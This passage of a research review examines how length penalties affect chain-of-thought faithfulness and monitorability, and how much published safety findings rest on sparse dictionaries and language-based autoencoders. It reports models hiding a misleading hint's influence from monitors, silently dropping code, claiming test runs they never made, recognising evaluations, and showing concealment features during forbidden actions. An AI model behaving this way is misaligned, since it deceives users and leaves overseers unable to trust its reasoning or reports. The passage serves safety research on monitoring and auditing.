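| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the shortest reasoning was not always the least faithful. With the group comparison, Qwen3-8B wrote 65% less, down to about 350 tokens per response, and its faithfulness score rose. With the 3,000-token target, Olmo3 wrote nearly three times as many tokens per response as Qwen3-8B, and its faithfulness score fell by 18 points.

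Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). The first correlation is partly built into the measure, because a less consistent model has a lower maximum faithfulness score. The settings also come from only nine trained models, so they are not 15 independent tests.

The diabetes dataset has the clearest example. Before training, Olmo3 answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its chain of thought gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of attempts when glucose was in the diabetic range, about half when it was prediabetic and a quarter when it was normal. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score from 76.7% to 11.8%. The chain of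 thought still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk, but the answers no longer reliably followed it.

In some cases, both consistency and faithfulness improved. On the bank data, Qwen3-4B became more consistent after training with a target length, and its faithfulness score rose by around 20 points. On the breast cancer recurrence data, Qwen3-8B improved on both measures.

Inconsistency doesn't explain every drop in full, though. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated how much of each drop the lower ceiling could explain, assuming that a model's score stays at the same fraction of its ceiling. It could explain more than half of the drop in eight of the 11 settings, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with the 512-token and 1,000-token targets. In those two settings, most of the drop must have come from text that was less informative about the model's answers.

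After length training, the chain of thought also became less useful for predicting what would change the model's answer. When the similar case led to a different answer, reading the chain of thought lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points even before training. In one pair of diabetes patients who differed only in genetic risk, Olmo3 answered no for the low-risk patient and yes for the medium-risk one. Its reasoning about the low-risk patient had dismissed genetic risk and relied on glucose. All three predictors correctly predicted its answer for the medium-risk patient until they were given this reasoning. After length training, accuracy on cases where the answer changed fell by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

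### Can a monitor still detect outside influence?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues first measured monitorability by testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked each model for help with a decision and included information about the user's preferences, either as a summary or in raw material such as emails or browsing history. Another language model then read only the chain of thought and judged whether the preferences had influenced the answer.

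Length training hardly affected scores on this test. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarizing the user's profile and then related the answer to the user's views.

The second test used 150 multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers added a sentence favoring a wrong option, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

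These losses depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length than on how many tokens the model wrote. The relative shortening had a correlation of 0.68 with the loss. Olmo3 with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did with a hard budget, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. To judge a chain of thought, a safety team therefore needs to know how long the model's reasoning was before the penalty, as well as its current length.

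The evidence disappeared in two ways. After training with the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B often left the misleading sentence out of its reasoning. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence only as confirmation, for example by writing that colleagues had "correctly" identified the condition. Those cases rose from 11% to 37%. Such a response still mentions the sentence, but it gives a monitor little evidence that the sentence caused the answer.

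Some models also became easier to mislead. The sentence about colleagues raised the probability that Qwen3-4B would choose the suggested answer by 21 percentage points before training and by 31 points after training with the 512-token target. The same penalty therefore increased the sentence's influence and made it harder to see. The penalty did not have this effect on the influence of user preferences, which changed by less than 3 points in 22 of 26 comparisons and decreased in the other four.

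Earlier results were also mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models that learned to exploit the reward reasoned in Chinese when they did so. They also cite a 2026 study that predicted a loss of monitorability and confirmed it on toy tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried to test an AI agent with a hidden aim on long tasks, but could not because even models with 32 billion parameters did not complete the tasks reliably enough.

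### The same models with opposite results

A simpler and more common faithfulness test also uses hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint when the answer switches to C.

Two researchers revisited this test in early 2026. They report that Arora and Zanette had found that length penalties made reasoning less faithful, by searching the text for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". When the two researchers applied a similar criterion to the same trained models, their results matched the earlier ones for all but one model. They then had a language model judge each text by a stricter rule that counts reasoning as faithful only if it says that the answer depends on the hint. On that measure, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger.

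Both results can be true at once. Suppose that after training, the share of switched answers that mention the hint falls from 60% to 45%, while the share that say they rely on it rises from 20% to 35%. The measures differ because some responses say something like "the professor thinks it's C, but I should work this out for myself" and then choose C anyway. The first measure counts these as faithful because they mention the hint, even though they deny its influence.

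The stricter rule is closer to what faithfulness means, but the looser one might help a person investigating a suspicious answer see that the model had noticed the hint, even if its importance is played down in the text. Neither measure is very stable. Moving the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end changed the rates considerably, and the two researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the original figures.

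They trained two more models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using Arora and Zanette's reward, and tested them on about 5,000 general-knowledge questions with several kinds of hint. Faithfulness on the stricter measure rose roughly in line with how much the penalty had shortened the models' reasoning on math problems, so the result does not depend on one set of models.

#### Were the shorter answers already more faithful?

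Shorter responses tended to be more faithful even before training. The penalty might therefore have made the models write their usual short responses more often, without changing what those responses contained. To check this, the researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's responses by length and calculated what the trained model's score would be if each length had kept its original rate of faithfulness:

expected score = Σ (trained model's share of responses at each length) × (original model's faithfulness at that length)

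Suppose the score rises from 20% to 40%, and this formula gives 28%. The change in length could then account for 8 of the 20 points, leaving 12 unexplained. In the experiment, about 59% of the gain at the strongest penalty was unexplained. Responses of the same length had become more likely to admit relying on the hint, and the researchers could not find out why. The training problems were pure math with no hints, so training did not directly reward such admissions.

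Answers to follow-up questions supported the same conclusion. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. Because models tend to favor either yes or no regardless of the question, they also asked each model to confirm that it had not relied on the hint. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the model trained with the penalty was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This held when both models read the same text, written by the original model.

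The hint test counts every switch to the suggested answer as an effect of the hint, but some models change their answers by chance. When that happens, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint isn't unfaithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that length training often makes models less consistent, so chance switches could make a trained model look less faithful than it is. The g-mean² score accounts for chance by comparing answers with and without the hint. The questions on which a model switches may also change during training, in which case the two faithfulness rates are measured on different questions.

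### Shortcuts in the work itself

A length penalty can also change how a model does a task. The two researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of 2,500 tokens that contained one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked how many mistakes there were. The original model went through every word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. With 100 attempts each, the gap is about 2.3 standard deviations, so it is probably real. Telling the model to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method.

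A monitor could at least detect this shortcut, because the model wrote down that it was checking by paragraph. In a programming test, a monitor missed a different shortcut. The task was to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The most heavily trained version of Qwen3-4B often stopped copying where the function had been and left out the rest of the code. A language model that read the chain of thought found no sign of the decision to stop there.

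The researchers then reordered the code so that a later part also needed changing, and the model's performance fully recovered. The model had been skipping only the parts it could have copied unchanged. The researchers considered this a mild form of laziness, since the model had made all the important edits. But a user who ran the returned code would still find functions missing, and neither the hint test nor the sycophancy test checks for such problems.

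### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Penalty | Model size (parameters) | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Comparison among correct responses | 1.5 and 7 billion | Text mentions the hint | Fell |
| 2026 retest | Same | 4 to 8 billion | Text says the answer depends on the hint | Rose |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Budget, target or group comparison | 4 to 8 billion | Text helps predict related answers | Fell in 11 of 15 settings |
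| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Same three | 4 to 8 billion | Monitor detects influence | Mostly held |

The choice of measure explains why the first two rows disagree, since the two researchers got both results from the same models. But it can't fully explain why Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results differ from the retest. Their monitor also checked for signs that the text gave the misleading sentence as a reason, which is close to the stricter hint test. Such signs became rarer in their most compressed models but more common in the retest.

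The degree of compression doesn't settle this either. The retest cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length, and faithfulness was still rising across the range it covered. The losses in the medical test were largest with an explicit 512-token target, which the retest never used. A model that has to finish near a length given in the prompt may leave things out differently from one that has gradually learned to be brief. That is a guess, and the teams also used different questions and versions of Qwen3-4B. Running both tests on the same models would help explain the difference in results, and the two researchers have published their trained models and responses.

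The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of large models. None of the models in the table has more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Guan and colleagues warn that larger models may rely less on their chain of thought, since they can do more of the work without writing it down. If so, a length penalty on a large model could remove more of the useful text with little loss of accuracy. The small models needed much of that text to get the answer right, which may have kept the penalty from removing it.

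Guan and colleagues also tested two ways to use extra computation to get more evidence from a model. The first replaces a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can have similar ability and a more informative chain of thought, but it uses more computation in total, which defeats the purpose of a length penalty. The second asks the model follow-up questions about what it did and gives the monitor the new reasoning as well. In preliminary tests, this substantially improved monitorability in many settings. A developer could keep everyday responses short and ask follow-up questions only about the answers that matter.

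## Which published safety conclusions rested on penalized tools?

Because a model's written reasoning can leave things out, developers also look for evidence inside the model. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several safety findings that depend partly on sparse dictionaries or transcoders. The sparsity penalty mostly makes these tools miss features that exist, so a finding that a concept is active is usually more reliable than a finding that it is absent. Claims about how strongly a concept is active, or which steps led to an answer, can be wrong in other ways.

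### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Training a chat model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to earn money.

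Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and used it as follows:

1. Record each latent's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after training on bad advice.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents that rose most.
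3. Steer the original model along each one and keep the 40 that produced the most malicious answers.
4. Adjust the steering strength for each of these, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and keep the ten with the most control over misalignment.

The strongest latent, latent 10, was named the toxic persona because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

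That result doesn't depend on the latent's readings being accurate. Steering adds the same vector to every token, whether or not the encoder reports the latent as active there. The team also scaled the vector to the typical length of an activation vector, so underestimated latent activations could not have made the steering too weak. A low k might have mixed other features into the direction, but the mixture would still control the behavior, and only the latent's name would be wrong. There is some separate evidence for the name, since the latent's peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that ask the model to play a transgressive character from harmless prompts (AUROC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (0.93).

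The paper's other claims depend on the tool to different degrees:

| Claim | What it needs | Evidence besides the latent's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on bad advice favors the persona | The right direction | Steering toward it lowers the training loss on bad advice |
| The latent separates misaligned models from aligned ones | A difference in size | A separate grader scored the models' answers |
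| It warns of trouble when 5% of the data is bad | A difference in size | Misalignment appears when more of the data is bad |
| Odd answers after training on human-written data have another cause | Absence | The answers are also incoherent |

The third claim is about an early warning, so the model's behavior can't confirm it when the warning appears. With 5% malicious code or health advice in the training data, the latent's activation rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

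TopK doesn't shrink such readings, but its cutoff can exaggerate a rise. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is normally distributed across tokens, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and has to exceed 1.0 to be among the top 64. The latent is then active on about 2% of tokens. If training raises the mean to 0.9, it is active on about 16%, so a one-eighth increase in the underlying signal makes the latent active about seven times as often. The increase is real, and the extra sensitivity may even help an alarm. But a developer who had decided how large a rise should cause concern would have to reconsider for a dictionary with a different k.

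The last claim is more vulnerable to absorption. Models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data sometimes gave mildly malicious answers, and Wang and colleagues did not think this was emergent misalignment, partly because latent 10 was not very active in these models. In Chanin and colleagues' tests on smaller models, absorption was worst in wide dictionaries with few active latents, and the dictionary containing latent 10 has both properties. More specific latents could therefore have taken over the persona's direction on the relevant texts.

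The conclusion also rested on other evidence. Malicious human-written data did not consistently cause more misalignment than harmless data, and misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the responses in four of the datasets, both problems became less common. The team also said its experiments did not rule out true emergent misalignment from human data.

Two checks would test the low reading without training another dictionary. The first is to look at the latent's pre-activation on tokens where it fell below the cutoff. This would reveal weak activity but not absorption, because absorption lowers the pre-activation itself. The second is to measure how far the fine-tuned model's average activation has moved along the latent's direction. This measurement does not use the encoder and would include any part of the direction that other latents had absorbed,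 but unrelated features with overlapping directions would also contribute to it.

The choice of dictionary also limits what the study can show about novelty. Using a single dictionary for both models avoids the false "chat-only" labels of an L1 crosscoder. But this dictionary was fitted to the base model, so it is unlikely to have latents for new concepts created by fine-tuning. It was therefore best able to find the kind of explanation the study proposes, that fine-tuning amplifies personas learned in pretraining. Steering independently supports this explanation, because the direction already had its effect in the original model.

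In one case, the team retrained a model that had become misaligned through insecure code, this time on correct health advice. After 35 steps, its misalignment score on the main behavioral test was down to 0.5%, but latent 10 had not returned to its original level. At the end of retraining, this model was also more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. The remaining activation may therefore reflect a real remnant of the bad training rather than a dictionary error.

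### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test might behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic has studied this in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The white-box part of the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers changes in the model's internals during training, probes for its representations of being tested, and experiments that inhibited those representations.

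*Tim Hua's Shortform*, a commentary on those experiments, reports that SAE latents related to evaluations became active more often during post-training. The number of activations can grow much faster than the signal, as in the bell-curve example, so the rise is better evidence that awareness increased than of how much it increased.

Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how researchers suppressed features that had been active while the model read a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more, though it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

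The steering result supports the claim that recognizing a test influenced the model's behavior. That support would be stronger if equally large pushes along unrelated directions had less effect, since any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. The reassuring part of the result depends more on the dictionary, because the experiment suppressed only certain evaluation features. The model may also recognize tests through features that have no latent, or whose latents the researchers did not choose. If so, some awareness remained, and the model could behave worse without it. The measured increase in misbehavior may therefore be too small, though the experiment gives no reason to think the model would behave worse.

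Researchers again used an SAE to assess Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card's methods, says the SAE came from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers found the features that mattered by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. Their labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another page of the summary, *Section 4a*, reports that features for concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them.

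Sparsity is unlikely to have created that pattern. The more likely errors are a misleading label or a latent that mixes several features. The forbidden actions are documented, so the dictionary was needed only to show what the model represented while taking them.

The same features also served as a filter. *Section 4b* describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those that activated SAE features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. If a feature fails to activate, the transcript may go unread, so the number of flagged transcripts is a poor estimate of how often the behavior occurs. A researcher could estimate the number missed by having people or another model read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, though this would only find cases where the behavior left some visible sign.

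Later cards draw similar conclusions. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 says interpretability analyses indicate that the model knows some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The Claude Sonnet 5 card, also from June, reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behavior so far. Even a biased tool can detect a signal that differs between tests and real use, which is all the first Sonnet 5 finding requires. The second finding depends on how completely an experiment can remove the awareness, because it concerns the size of the effect.

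### An audit with a known answer

In 2025, Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on a model that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data.

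Auditors of this model only had to find signs of the hidden objective, not measure how strong those signs were. Absorption or a missing latent could have caused a team to overlook the objective, but is very unlikely to have led three teams to the correct answer. The researchers already knew the answer, so the teams' success needed no further confirmation. But this result isn't enough to estimate how often an SAE would miss a hidden objective. That would require auditing many models with different flaws, and some with none.

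*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer tool on the same misaligned model. AI auditing agents given this tool, which describes activations in words, found the root cause more effectively than agents with the baseline tools. They could also succeed without the training data that had caused the problem, which earlier agents had not done. This qualifies the earlier successes, because access to the data can make up for features that a dictionary lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that SAEs can have "unpredictable coverage gaps".

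### Steps that a circuit shows or leaves out

Anthropic's best-known circuit-tracing findings, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the cross-layer transcoder method described earlier, whose sparsity penalty can make two steps look like one. When an attribution graph does show an intermediate step, the step appears despite the penalty's bias toward merging steps.

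In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed it reaching Austin by way of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate step, although the model could also be using a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

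Another finding was that Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line before it began writing that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with their own tool, which has no sparsity penalty. The tool's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two.

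With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in the conversion back to an activation. The experiment can't confirm the individual connections in Haiku's graph because it used a different model, but it does show that planning ahead can be found without a sparse transcoder.

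The evidence is more varied for explanations that don't match the computation. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes a hard math problem where the user suggested an answer. The model worked backward from the suggestion, choosing steps that would lead to it. This claim is about a connection the graph shows, and researchers can also test it without a transcoder by changing the suggested answer and checking whether the steps change too.

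The summary also describes a model that claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number. Anthropic reported that its interpretability methods found no evidence of the calculation, but those methods relied on a tool that tends to hide intermediate steps. Asking the model for many such cosines and measuring the accuracy of its answers would partly check the finding. If the answers were no better than guesses, the model could not have been calculating them successfully, whatever the transcoder had missed. If they were accurate, it would be more likely that the tool had missed a real calculation.

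### The move to descriptions in words

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in research. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes work on a version that averages activations over a whole conversation turn. But the white-box section of its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on a natural language autoencoder (NLA), as did the card for Claude Opus 5. Google DeepMind had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority after its disappointing results with probes.

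An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both adapted from the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's usual input vector and writes a description of the activation. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error in this prediction.

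That reward does not depend on whether people can understand the descriptions. The researchers therefore first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, then add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The descriptions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% by the end of training. They keep the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings.

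An NLA therefore replaces a sparsity penalty with a KL penalty, which has its own bias. If the penalty compares the verbalizer with its starting version and the reward is minus the squared error, the formula for π* in KL-penalized training applies. Suppose the starting version is 1,000 times less likely to write one description than another. After training, the less likely description becomes the more likely one only if its squared error is lower than the other's by more than β log 1,000, or 6.9β. With β = 0.01, that is 0.07 for an activation with a squared length of 1. The penalty would favor details that a summary of the text would mention over unusual statements about the model's internal state. The real training objective is somewhat different, so the figure is only an illustration.

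NLAs also invent details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. But a single statement from an NLA can be false even when it is specific, whereas sparse dictionaries typically err by leaving something out. If an NLA's description omits something, that is also only weak evidence that it is absent, because the descriptions miss 20–40% of the variance.

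No one can directly verify whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the NLA's readings varied as they should. The readings indicated awareness of testing more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These results support using an NLA to compare one set of transcripts with another, but they don't establish the true rate of awareness in either set.

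For the September card, an AI investigator used an NLA to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. Humans then reviewed the patterns it found. In one chat about a browser game, the model wrote that its second strategy won decisively "in my runs". According to the NLA's description at that point, the model had never run the test and was making the story up. The transcript confirms that the model never ran the test, since it had no tool for running code, but can't confirm that the model knew it was inventing the result.

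In another case, the model spent many simulated months supporting an emotionally dependent user and behaved well. The descriptions repeatedly called the conversation a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model briefly considered in its reasoning whether the conversation was a role-play or a test. The repeated descriptions and the later remark suggest that the model saw itself as being graded, but neither proves that it did so from the start.

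Anthropic found ten such patterns, including one in which the model behaved as if the user had approved an action when the user had not. It judged that none of them indicated significant misalignment. This judgment is about patterns the tool did find, so it doesn't depend on the tool finding nothing, as the cosine claim does. But the search was narrow. The investigator read transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The search was therefore unlikely to find a problem that didn't show in the model's behavior or that appeared later in training.

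### Has a developer relied on a silent feature?

No developer in these cases argued that a model was honest because a deception latent stayed at zero. The closest examples are the low activity of the toxic persona in models trained on human data and the missing cosine calculation. OpenAI had other evidence for the first, and neither was a reason for releasing a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader claim of absence, arguing that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in most situations. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Evidence from inside the models can support the alignment assessment, but the conclusion doesn't rest on that evidence alone.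 The report also lists as a limitation that the models' awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic's view of the risk also depends on how its models behave in tests. The September card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", a change that reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, as the August report had discussed. The card also reports no sign that Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. That claim came from reading 800 transcripts, 500 of them from a version without safeguards, and not from an NLA or an SAE, so a dictionary's penalty could not have affected it. The claim could still be wrong if the model hid its intentions in what it wrote.

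### Disclosure and reruns

Wang and colleagues published the main settings of their dictionary, including its size, the value of k, the number of training tokens and the strength of the extra term for dead latents. Outsiders can use these settings to judge which biases are likely, but they would need GPT-4o's activations to repeat the study on that model.

The white-box section of the September card names the NLA and cites its paper, but doesn't give the penalty strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained NLAs for several open models, so others can vary the KL penalty for those models, though it is unclear whether the results would carry over to Claude. The most recent Claude card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on the model's internals. Outside scrutiny of system cards is also growing.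 A research center at Simula has compared those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

No one appears to have published a rerun of any of these assessments with a different sparsity level or penalty strength. Their conclusions may still be right, and several have evidence of a kind that a rerun would not provide. The persona direction controls behavior, the hidden objective was known in advance, and a second tool found planning in a second model. A rerun would be most useful for checking the persona's early warning at 5% bad data and its low activity after training on human-written data. OpenAI trained the original dictionary on 136 billion tokens, so repeating that work at several values of k would take a lot of computation. Measuring the shift along latent 10's direction would take far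 less, since it needs only the saved direction and activations from before and after fine-tuning.
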